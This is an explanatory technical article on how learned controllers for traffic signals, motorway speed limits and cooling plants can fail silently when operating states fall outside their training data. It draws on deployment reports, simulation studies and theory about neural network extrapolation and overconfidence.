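# Silent failure of learned infrastructure controllers in unfamiliar operating states

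## Learned controllers and the operating states they train on

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns measurements of a physical system into control actions using a rule fitted to data. Engineers have built such controllers for traffic signals, motorway speed limits, data networks, cooling plants and parts of power grids. How well the rule works depends on the range of conditions in those data. Outside that range, the program still issues an action every time it runs, and the action looks like any other. A silent failure is a harmful wrong action that neither the controller nor its monitors flag in time.

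Suppose a learned controller runs the signal at a junction on the main road out of a hillside suburb. It trained on weekday traffic, with commuters heading into the city in the morning and back in the evening, and steady cross traffic all day. One afternoon a wildfire starts, and within half an hour nearly every car in the suburb needs the same outbound lanes. This traffic is realistic. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) reports that movement on the busiest evacuation corridors in the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles was 76 to 288% above normal, based on Facebook data rather than vehicle counts. *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas and Emergency Traffic Management* (2020) points out that junctions designed for daily flow from many directions are poorly suited to heavy one-way flow.

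Conventional signals have this problem too. Most timing plans reflect typical traffic patterns, according to the *Signal Timing Manual* from National Academies Press. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Using Highways During Evacuation Operations for Events with Advance Notice* describes three remedies: preparing timing plans beforehand, setting signals to flash, and having a police officer work the signal by hand. All three depend on a person deciding that the normal programme no longer fits.

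### The control loop

Every controller repeatedly measures, decides and acts. The best-documented learned controller system on a public road sets speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*. Roadside radar measures traffic speed and occupancy (how densely traffic fills the road), and software averages the readings over 90 seconds. Each of the 67 controllers then receives five numbers: speed and occupancy at its own sensor, speed and occupancy at the next sensor upstream, and the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. A neural network uses these numbers to pick one of five limits between 30 and 70 mph, which the sign over the road displays. Drivers may or may not slow down, and 30 seconds later the controller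 repeats the process on traffic that its last decision helped to shape.

The system replaced a rule-based one that mainly posted a speed limit close to the actual speed of traffic. Rule-based controllers generally use thresholds, such as lowering the limit when density passes a certain value. An engineer can read a threshold and work out what it will do in conditions that have never occurred. A neural network's rule is a large set of fitted weights, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them about how the network would act in an evacuation.

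Rule-based control can also perform worse in unfamiliar traffic. In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) simulated one junction under 20 demand patterns. They tuned a rule-based controller and a learned one to each pattern, then tested each resulting controller on all 20. Travel times rose for both types as traffic moved further from the pattern used for tuning, but distance from that pattern generally explained more of the rise for the learned controllers. Taschin and Tonguz suggest this may be because engineers tune rules to broad traffic patterns, while training fits a learned controller closely to one distribution, but they did not test this explanation separately.

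In cooling plants and buildings, the learned controller often sits one level higher, in an arrangement called supervisory control. The older equipment keeps its own local loops, typically PID controllers, which adjust a valve or fan according to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The learned controller supplies the loop's target (its setpoint), such as a water temperature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments of this kind on the chillers of two commercial buildings. The learned controller there sent twelve values, some setpoints and some on-off switches, and handed control back to the building's standard sequence when it had no safe action available. The local loops limit what the learned controller can break directly, but they will still follow a bad setpoint.

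### Reinforcement learning

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves through trial, error and a numerical score. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, set out signal control in its vocabulary. The *state* $s$ is what the controller observes, for instance the queue on each approach. The *action* $a$ is the choice of which compatible movements get a green light. The *reward* $r$ scores each step, say by subtracting a point for every waiting car. The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule from states to actions, and it is what finally runs at the junction. A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow in the long run if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on:

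$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. A controller that knew $Q^*$ would simply take the action with the highest value. In practice a neural network approximates it. Each training step supplies a state, an action, a reward and the next state $s'$, and the training program adjusts the network to shrink the squared mismatch

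$$\left(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)^2$$

so that the estimate for the present agrees with the reward just received plus the estimate for what comes next. Every correction therefore comes from a step that occurred in training. For a queue longer than any in training, the network still outputs a value for each possible green, no correction has ever touched those values directly, and the controller still takes the largest. (Some methods, including the one behind the I-24 speed limits, adjust the policy directly. They depend on training experience in the same way.)

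Collecting these steps on the live plant is impractical. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) notes that data-centre operators cannot practically run thousands of trial episodes, each as long as a year of simulated building operation. The steps therefore have to come from simulators and logs.

In a simulator, a controller can take terrible actions without harming anyone, and engineers can create any conditions they think of. The controller trains only on the conditions they include. The I-24 policy trained on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight controllers and a single merging ramp. Heavy inflow built a queue for one hour, and half that inflow let the queue clear in the next.

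Logged data come from the real plant, but they include only the actions that its operators or its old controller took, and a program learning from them cannot try a different action to see what would have happened. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power stations that was trained entirely on one to two years of operating records from more than 800 sensors. The review also describes fitting a neural network to the log and using it as the simulator, but this simulator has gaps wherever the log does.

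### Inside and outside the training data

The *operating state* is the condition of the controlled system at one moment, including its loads, flows, temperatures and the equipment in service. The controller receives only the part of this state that its sensors measure. The *operating region* is the set of operating states in which the controller is meant to work. The *training distribution* describes which states appeared in training and how often. A state is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the training data by a stated measure.

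The evacuation is within the controller's operating region, because the controller is meant to handle whatever traffic arrives unless somebody switches the signal to flash or manual control. But the evacuation is outside the controller's training distribution.

The measure has to be stated because an obvious one can miss a change in operating state. Taschin and Tonguz used 20 demand patterns that each totaled 4,000 vehicles in an hour but divided them differently among the movements through the junction. A monitor that tracked only total volume would have rated every pattern as familiar. Their measure compares the number of vehicles on each movement in five-minute intervals and counts the intervals in which two patterns differ by more than a threshold that traffic engineers already use.

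A learned controller can also cope with conditions that differ from its training data, such as a modest change in traffic volume. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tested a trained signal controller in simulation with demand raised by 15% and no retraining. Average delay was 29.4 seconds per vehicle, against 46.8 for an actuated controller (one that responds to vehicle detectors) and 52.1 for fixed timings. The learned controller also outperformed both when demand was 15% below the training level. A change in the pattern of demand is more dangerous. The controller in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), also tested in simulation, handled new patterns that resembled its training pattern but performed worse on substantially different ones.

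The I-24 controllers work every day on inputs measurably unlike the simulated ones, without obvious harm. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared sensor readings from ten real days with readings from ten simulator runs, using the Wasserstein distance (roughly, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other). The real days differed more from the simulation than from one another. Over six months, at signs with the standard 70 mph maximum, hand-written safety guards changed only about 2% of the controllers' decisions, though the share rose to about 13% in the eastbound peak. Zhang and colleagues interpret the low rate of intervention as robustness. That interpretation is only partly supported, because the guards check operating rules, such as whether the posted limit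 is close to the actual speed of traffic, and a limit can pass these checks and still be a poor choice.

### Three kinds of change

With **new inputs**, the controller receives readings that training rarely or never produced, but the system responds to control as it always did. In the suburb, the outbound queue is three times longer than on any weekday, but cars still pull away from a green light at the usual rate. Taschin and colleagues use the standard name, covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the relation $P(y\mid x)$ between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. More training data would in principle fix the problem.

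**New system behaviour.** Familiar readings can be followed by unfamiliar outcomes. On an ordinary Tuesday, one green light clears eight cars waiting on the outbound road. Early in an evacuation, the same eight cars are the front of a column, and one green no longer clears the queue. The probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of the next state, given the current state and action, has changed, so the controller's learned values are out of date. Because the current reading is not unusual, a check on that reading alone cannot detect the change.

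Driving may also change during evacuations, and sources differ on how much. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026) cites data from two Californian wildfires in which free-flow speed fell by about 1 to 3.5 km/h and maximum flow by 2 to 5%. *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* (2025) states that maximum flows in evacuations may differ substantially from normal, and rejects models fitted to normal traffic for that reason. If the wildfire figures are typical, changes in who arrives and when pose a greater risk to a signal controller than changes in how they drive.

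**States that the controller's own actions bring about.** The states a system passes through depend on the policy that controls it, and Su and colleagues include this dependence in their formal definition of the problem. Suppose the controller gives the outbound road its weekday share of green, and the queue grows until it blocks the junction behind. The next reading is further from the training data than the last, so less of that data supports the next decision. A wrong action in an unfamiliar state can therefore lead to an even less familiar one. A controller can also reach unfamiliar states without a fire or any other outside change, because a policy trained on logs will choose differently from the operators who produced them and can enter states that those operators always avoided.

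### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. For example, Su and colleagues note that historical records of power-grid operation in extreme weather are often too few or unrepresentative to cover the possible operating states. Records from more ice storms would reduce the uncertainty about how the grid behaves during one.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, and more data would not reduce it. Ten years of vehicle counts can fix the average flow at a junction at eight in the morning very precisely, and still not settle whether the next half minute brings four cars or nine. (A new detector further up the road would help, but that changes what the controller measures. More of the same counts would not.)

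An operator who wants to know whether the controller is in an unfamiliar state needs a measure of its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in its training data. A single figure that also includes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the traffic itself, can be high at an ordinary junction with erratic arrivals, even though the controller has trained on thousands of similar mornings.

### In service and in simulation

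The I-24 system went live on 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. It also provides some of the better field evidence on sudden events. Zhang and colleagues labelled 546 episodes of congestion outside the daily pattern, caused by crashes and other incidents, and found that the learned controllers responded on average within a minute of the start. Some of these data date from before the launch, when the controllers received live data but did not yet set the signs. The quick responses are weak evidence about less familiar conditions, because the controllers receive only nearby speed and occupancy data, and a queue behind a crash probably produces readings much like those from a rush-hour queue.

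Traffic signals are further behind in adopting learned controllers. Most systems follow fixed timings, detector inputs or adaptive rules, according to *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025). Taschin and colleagues, who all list an affiliation with the company Virtual Traffic Lights, write that adoption of deep reinforcement learning for signals "has not been forthcoming" and name distribution shift as a main obstacle. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) likewise puts unexpected demand outside the training set first among the remaining challenges.

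Learned controllers have been used more in the field for cooling. Su and colleagues list examples in Google's data centres, commercial buildings and small telecommunications sites. Sources disagree about whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning. The economics survey does not treat this as confirmed because there is no public primary source, and the system may have used predictive control, in which a learned model forecasts the results of candidate actions and a search picks the best. It would be a learned controller in either case. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

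In power generation, Su and colleagues report a learned tuner on four gas turbines and DeepThermal at four coal-fired plants in China. The coal-plant experiments they describe lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and raised combustion efficiency by up to about half a percent, so they provide little evidence about rare states. Overall, they find that operators have piloted and applied such methods in "low-risk, small-scale systems", and they advise against using them for core grid dispatch or for the relays that isolate faults within milliseconds. For factory energy systems, *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few real deployments, one of them in a research factory. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid control that grid operators helped design, runs entirely in simulation.

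## Why a controller can be wrong without raising an alarm

An error by a learned controller is a silent failure when the action is harmful, the operating state is unlike the training data, and no monitor flags the problem in time. Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase more broadly. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) applies it to the general tendency of learned systems to process unexpected inputs without a warning. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) counts every wrong classification with a high confidence score, whether or not the image is unusual.

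The harm has to come from the action. Long queues will form in a wildfire evacuation whatever the signal does, so the controller has caused harm only if a different choice of green light would have cleared much more traffic. The harm also has to reach the system as a whole. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should judge unfamiliar data by the competence of the whole robot, not of the learned model alone. By that standard, a slightly low water flow in a cooling plant is an error but not yet a harm if the fans can make up for it.

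The alarm can come from the controller or from any monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the stated operating conditions, monitors that compare inputs with the training data, and monitors that look for signs that the model is about to err. An alarm from any of these counts if it leaves time to act, which excludes one that sounds only after the queue has blocked the junction behind.

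### Hard cases

A controller can still work correctly in an unfamiliar state. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how common this can be. They tested an image classifier that was right on 94% of ordinary test images and still right on 80% after they doubled the brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would have discarded four correct answers for each error it caught.

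A harmful error in a state that training covered well falls outside the definition, even if nobody notices it. A monitor that only checks for unfamiliar inputs will miss the error, but ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it because ordinary test data contain the state.

Some states are unfamiliar only as combinations of familiar conditions. A cooling plant's records may include many hot afternoons and many days with one chiller out of service, but never both at once, because maintenance always happens in winter. When both occur together, every reading is within its usual range, so a detector has to score the readings jointly. A harmful action that goes unflagged on such a day is still a silent failure. According to the theory in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a network trained without the necessary combinations can extrapolate wrongly even when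 the relation it has to learn is linear.

If a valve sticks half shut and no sensor measures the change, the same pump command delivers less water, but the controller's readings may look ordinary for some time. The plant is still in an unfamiliar operating state, because the definition concerns the state of the plant and not the readings. Similarly, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) uses "out-of-distribution" only for severe changes in how the system responds to actions, and treats sensor noise as a separate problem.

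Slow sensor drift is the hardest case. Suppose a water-temperature sensor reads a little lower each month, so the controller supplies a little less cooling. At first the plant is in a familiar state and only the sensor is wrong. If the error keeps growing, the controller eventually pushes the plant into warmer states than any in its training data, and from then on a harmful action can meet all three conditions. No single reading reveals the drift. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) points out that establishing that a distribution has changed takes many samples, whereas one sample can be enough to spot an anomaly. Most detection methods work on batches of stored data, according to *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), although gradual change needs to be detected during operation.

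### Sensor faults, attacks and bad rewards

An abrupt sensor fault, such as a vehicle detector stuck at zero, gives the controller false information about the system it controls, which may be in an ordinary state. The remedy is to replace the detector rather than add training data.

In a deliberate attack, someone chooses false information to cause an error. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) found in simulation that changes of at most 5% to the demand and renewable-generation values could mislead learned voltage controllers badly enough to push the grid outside its safe range. Results like these are weak evidence of how often silent failures will happen, because the conditions in a heatwave or an evacuation are not chosen to mislead the controller.

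If the reward is badly chosen, a controller can learn behavior that scores well in training but is wrong. For example, if the reward subtracts a point for each waiting car but ignores how long each car has waited, a traffic-signal controller may hold one driver on a side street for many cycles. This can happen even in traffic conditions that are common in the training data, so adding more data from those conditions will not fix it.

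### An output for every input

The I-24 network can output any of five speed limits but has no output for "unknown", and neither does a network that outputs a water flow or a valve position. Engineers can add one or attach a separate monitor, but standard training produces neither. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a network performs the same operation outside its training data as inside it, so it produces an output just as readily.

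For one very common type of network, what happens outside the data is easy to describe. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within region $i$ its output follows a straight-line formula:

$$f(x)=W_i x+b_i$$

Training adjusts the weights so that many short straight pieces closely follow a curve where there are data. Past the last data point, nothing forces another bend, and the last piece continues indefinitely.

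Suppose a cooling plant needs a water flow equal to the square of its load divided by 100, and the controller trained on loads from 40 to 80. At load 80 the correct flow is 64, and the slope of the curve is $2\times 80/100=1.6$. Assume the network has learned the curve perfectly up to that point and continues with exactly that slope. At load 120 it outputs

$$64+1.6\times(120-80)=128$$

but the plant needs $120^2/100=144$. For any load $L$ above 80, the shortfall is $(L-80)^2/100$.

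| Load | Flow needed | Network's output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 90 | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| 120 | 144 | 128 | 16 |
| 160 | 256 | 192 | 64 |

The error is tiny just outside the training range, so a cautious trial at load 90 would be reassuring, but the error quadruples each time the distance from the edge doubles. The output of 128 at load 120 also looks plausible, because the flow has risen with the load. A real network would probably do slightly worse, because its last piece cuts across the curve. If that piece joined the correct flows at loads 70 and 80, its slope would be 1.5 and the output at load 120 would be 124.

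Trained networks show the same pattern in experiments. Xu and colleagues found that straight lines fit the outputs of ReLU networks almost perfectly outside their training range ($R^2$ above 0.99 in every case). They also proved that the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. Rocha and colleagues trained a network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. At $x=200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

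The straight-line extension can still be correct at any distance from the training data if the true relation is also a straight line and the data cover every direction. Many relations in infrastructure are close to straight over a modest range, which may partly explain why learned controllers often tolerate modest changes in demand.

Not all designs extrapolate in a straight line. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer normalisation step, which rescales the values inside a network to a common size, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a fixed bound, however extreme the input. Small networks behaved similarly in the paper's experiments. This would prevent an absurd command, but a bounded output can still be wrong. If the output in the cooling example levelled off at 64, the shortfall at load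 120 would be 80 instead of 16.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of networks with very many inputs often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is roughly the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. In the cooling example, with squared error and training loads spread evenly, it would be a flow of about 37. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift more dangerous in some respects than a runaway output, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion. Kang and colleagues suggest using the drift by designing the training loss so that the constant is a cautious choice. However, their evidence comes from images and text, and many controllers have far fewer inputs (the I-24 controllers have five).

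### High confidence far from the data

A classifier usually converts its raw scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into confidences that add up to one, using the softmax formula:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r}}$$

A controller that chooses among a few discrete actions can use the same formula. If its confidences became nearly equal across the actions in unfamiliar states, an operator could set an alarm for low confidence.

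Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network can be highly confident on inputs unlike any it was trained on. When almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, where every score is linear in $\alpha$. Unless the top two scores have the same slope, the gap between them grows without limit, and softmax confidence in the top action approaches 100%. If two actions score $2\alpha$ and $1.5\alpha$, confidence in the higher-scoring one rises from 73% at $\alpha=2$ to above 99.99% at $\alpha=20$, only because the input is larger.

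The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in the outer regions, a condition Hein and colleagues think trained networks almost always meet. It also implies that rescaling the softmax or rejecting low-confidence outputs will not solve the problem. But it does not specify how far from the training data an input must be, or show that the confident answer is wrong. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas road occupancy cannot exceed 100% and a pump has a maximum flow. The theorem does not apply to a controller that outputs a setpoint directly, since there is no softmax. A controller that picks the action with the highest learned value has no confidence figure either, and that value may be highest only because it is the most overestimated. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee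 that confidence will fall in unfamiliar states, but does not establish that a particular signal controller will be overconfident in a particular evacuation.

Measurements on real data are mixed. Kang and colleagues found that classifiers generally became less confident as images departed from the training set, with exceptions such as deliberately manipulated images. Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on four medical imaging tasks and found that none reliably prevented silent failures. They discarded the least confident cases step by step and averaged the error rate among the cases that remained. For skin lesions, using the plain softmax score, this average was 0.5% on familiar data and 49% on lesion subtypes held out of training. Infrastructure data differ greatly from skin photographs, but this result is a good reason not to assume that a confidence score that works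 on familiar cases will work on new ones.

### Why the plant stays quiet

The plant's own alarms may not catch a bad command. Most are limit alarms, which compare a measured quantity such as temperature or pressure with a fixed bound and do not check whether a command was right. In the cooling example, the learned controller sends a setpoint of 128, which is 11% less water than the plant needs, and the local loop holds the flow at 128. An alarm on the difference between flow and setpoint stays off because there is no difference. If the pump can deliver 200, the flow is also well below its upper limit, so the water circuit appears normal.

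The rooms should start to warm up, but the fans also have local loops, which raise the fan speed as the air warms and bring the temperature back to target. An operator watching the temperature therefore sees no change until the fans reach full speed. The temperature then climbs and sets off the alarm, but by then no spare fan capacity is left to slow the rise. An alarm on fan speed would have sounded earlier.

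*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so that no trend becomes apparent (quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020). This happened on a China Airlines 747 in 1985. One engine slowly lost power, and the autopilot corrected the resulting turn until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

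### Conventional controllers fail silently too

That autopilot was not a learned controller, so one could object that silent failure is a problem with automation in general and has little to do with neural networks. Norman (1990) made the general case in *The “problem” of automation*, well before learned controllers were common. He attributed the trouble to inadequate feedback when a situation exceeds what the automatic equipment can handle. A lookup table for water flow that stops at load 80 would also output 128 at load 120 if the software extended the last slope.

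The objection is right about masking, and better feedback from local loops would help with both kinds of controller. But the table ends at a load of 80, so an engineer can add an alarm there without knowing anything else about the plant. A learned controller with 50 inputs has no such obvious limit, and checking the range of each input will miss combinations that never occurred in training but whose individual values are all in range. Dario and colleagues add that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and then they have no complete written boundary to check against.

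Retraining can also change which inputs a controller handles correctly. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives correct answers, and note that a network with different weights will probably have a different scope. If a plant retrains its controller every month, the controller may therefore mishandle a heatwave just like one it handled well last summer, even though the equipment and operating manual have not changed.

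## Traffic signals under new demand patterns and road networks

Researchers test which conditions a signal controller can handle by training it under one simulated condition and running it under another without retraining. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, many studies compare the controller only with fixed timings, although actuated control is the usual practice at real junctions.

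A *phase* is a green period for one traffic movement or for several that do not conflict. An actuated controller uses detectors to hold the green while cars keep arriving, and ends it at the first long gap or after a fixed maximum time. An *origin-destination pattern* is a table of how many vehicles per hour travel from each entrance to each exit. At a single junction, it shows how many cars turn and how many go straight on from each approach.

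A controller can face more traffic in the same proportions, a different turning pattern, or a road network it never trained on. A wildfire evacuation changes the volume and the turning pattern at once.

### New volumes

A learned controller that handles a moderate rise in traffic volume can still fail at a larger one. In *SelectLight*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated 28 junctions in the Chinese city of Lianyungang at a baseline volume and at 1.5 and 2 times that volume. They trained a local controller, which uses only its own junction's detectors to decide whether to keep the current phase or move to the next. A networked controller makes the same decision but also exchanges information with neighbouring junctions. In SelectLight, the paper's own design, a conventional optimiser generates several workable signal plans and the learned part only selects one.

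The table shows queueing delay relative to actuated control for controllers trained at the baseline volume, calculated from the delay totals in the paper.

| Test volume | Local | Networked | SelectLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −7% | −11% | −22% |
| 1.5 times baseline | −7% | −11% | −22% |
| Twice baseline | +43% | +5% | −14% |

At 1.5 times the baseline volume, the local controller kept its full advantage, but at twice the baseline it caused 43% more delay than actuated control. A trial at the lower of these volumes would therefore have missed the failure. The same design trained at the doubled volume had 14% less delay than actuated control, so a learned controller could have handled this traffic. Each figure averages eight simulation runs but comes from a single trained controller, so a controller from another training run might fail at a different volume.

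Hand-written rules can also fail when demand doubles. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (Shi, Devailly and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a simulated network that none of its controllers had trained on. A simple rule that switches phase when stopped cars outnumber moving ones had 52% less delay than fixed timings in normal traffic but 53% more in heavy traffic. Three learned controllers designed to work on many networks had 60–69% less delay than fixed timings in normal traffic and 26–38% less in heavy traffic.

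### New turning patterns

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, by Dickens Kwesiga and colleagues, tests a learned controller on new turning patterns at one simulated junction. The junction has eight phases, each serving either the left turn or the through traffic from one of the four approaches. Two phases run at a time, in one of eight allowed pairs. The controller receives the number of vehicles in every approach lane and the elapsed green time, then picks a pair. A filter removes any pair that the timing rules forbid at that moment.

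One model was trained only on demand pattern A, and another on patterns A, B and C. The actuated controller's timings were optimised separately for each test pattern. On pattern A, both learned models reduced average delay on every movement. The reductions were smallest for through traffic on the main street (11 to 14%) and largest on the cross street (23 to 32%).

Kwesiga and colleagues then tested both models on three patterns that neither had trained on. They measured the difference between patterns as one minus the structural similarity index, which compares two tables by their averages, spread and how closely their entries vary together. A difference of zero means the patterns are identical.

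| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the nearest of A, B and C | Model trained on A | Model trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Better than actuated control on most movements, but not westbound through traffic | Much the same |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Worse than the other model on several busy movements | Slightly worse than the other model on two quiet left turns |
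| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Worse than actuated control on eastbound left turns and through traffic | Better than actuated control on most movements, slightly worse on two quiet left turns |

The paper reports the results on these patterns in charts and descriptions, without percentages. Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that the model trained on three patterns beats actuated control even when demand is highly dissimilar. The differences in the table weaken that conclusion, because pattern D is far from A but much closer to B, which this model had trained on. They never tested the three-pattern model on demand as far from its training data as pattern D was from the single-pattern model's.

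The comparison also favors the actuated controller over the learned ones, because its timings were made for pattern D. A real signal facing an unexpected pattern would still be using its old timings. The single-pattern model performed worse than a well-tuned signal on some movements, but it might still have beaten an actuated signal tuned for pattern A. In Taschin and Tonguz's tests, rule-based controllers also did worse on patterns they were not tuned for.

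The junction is hypothetical and has no right turns, and the simulated drivers follow the software's default settings, uncalibrated against real traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues kept demand between 0.5 and 1.05 times the junction's capacity, a range an evacuation could easily exceed. They reasoned that well above capacity, most phases run to their maximum length and both types of controller behave much like fixed-time signals.

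Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated demand surges and incidents at a four-way junction, using demand data from a real junction. They trained a controller on an ordinary weekday morning, then multiplied traffic from the north by 2.5 for two hours, as if a large event had just ended there. Travel times were much longer than with a controller trained on the surge, and varied widely between runs. When an incident blocked some lanes instead, travel times almost tripled in extreme cases.

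Controllers trained on these events beat actuated control by 4% in the surge and 22% in the incident, compared with 33% in ordinary traffic. A controller already trained on ordinary traffic adapted to the surge within a couple of training episodes, each four simulated hours long. This fast adaptation is useful only for events that engineers have thought to simulate.

### New road networks

Moving a controller to another city can erase its advantage even at ordinary traffic volumes. Luo and colleagues swapped controllers between Lianyungang and Jiading, a district of Shanghai, again in simulation. In Jiading, the local controller from Lianyungang had 5% more delay than actuated control, and the networked one had 42% more. In Lianyungang, the local and networked controllers from Jiading had 21% and 17% more delay than actuated control. The networked controller had coped better with doubled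 demand but did far worse in Jiading, so a controller that handles one kind of change well may not handle another.

After the swap, SelectLight beat actuated control by 11% in Jiading and 20% in Lianyungang. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a controller whose learned part sets only one coefficient in a conventional control rule. The controller was trained on a network in Qinzhou and run unchanged in Lianyungang, where its average delay was only 2.4% higher than that of a version trained there.

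Both designs limit what the learned part can decide, and the conventional part recalculates its choices for the new network, which probably explains much of their success. However, the conventional part also depends on assumptions. SelectLight relies on a calibrated model of how vehicles move between junctions, and Luo and colleagues leave incidents and missing observations to future work.

Training on varied road networks may also help. Shi and colleagues trained controllers on small, randomly generated networks and tested them on simulated parts of Manhattan and Luxembourg. In Manhattan, with 20% of vehicle readings missing, the learned controllers had 64 to 73% less delay than fixed timings. *LATS* (2026) instead trained policies on a uniform five-by-five grid and tested them on a simulated Monaco network. The policies were sensitive to the change, which the paper attributes to the grid's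 lack of variety.

Missing sensor data can remove learned controllers' advantage over fixed timings on a new network. In tests by Shi and colleagues, when a reading was missing, the controller received zeros for the vehicle's speed and position but still received its lane. With 60% of readings missing in Luxembourg, two of the three learned controllers caused 14% and 22% more delay than fixed timings, which use no sensors.

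Training with sensor failures reduces this problem. Rodrigues and Azevedo set about 16% of queue readings to zero during both training and testing. Their best version had average travel times of 222 to 286 seconds, depending on how much information each failure removed. The average under actuated control with working sensors was 300 seconds.

### From the simulator to the street

Moving a controller from a simulator to a real junction also changes the sensors, drivers and signal equipment it works with. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used a second simulator in place of a real street. They built ten networks from five real locations and calibrated the two simulators until a controller performed nearly the same in both. Then they changed one thing at a time, such as the detectors, the delay before a command takes effect, or how drivers behave in snow.

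Every kind of change made performance worse. Command delays reduced it the most. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but the signals carried it out 20 to 60 seconds later. Performance also tended to drop more on congested networks. Two learned controllers usually got worse by similar amounts under the same change, which suggests the problem is not specific to one learning algorithm.

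These results come from simulation, and Luo and colleagues list field evaluation as future work. Al Rafi and colleagues tested one change at a time and left lane closures and combined changes to future work, but an evacuation could cause several changes at once.

### A queue beyond the last detector

A signal controller can fail without any unusual reading because its detectors cover only part of the road. If they cover the last 100 metres before the stop line and each queued car takes up about 7 metres, the controller can count at most 14 cars per lane.

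Now suppose that 15 cars per lane arrive in every 90-second signal cycle, and the controller's weekday green clears only 10. The queue grows by five cars per cycle, so after three cycles it contains 15 cars and fills the detection zone. After half an hour it contains 100 cars and stretches back 700 metres, but the detector reading at the end of each red light is still 14.

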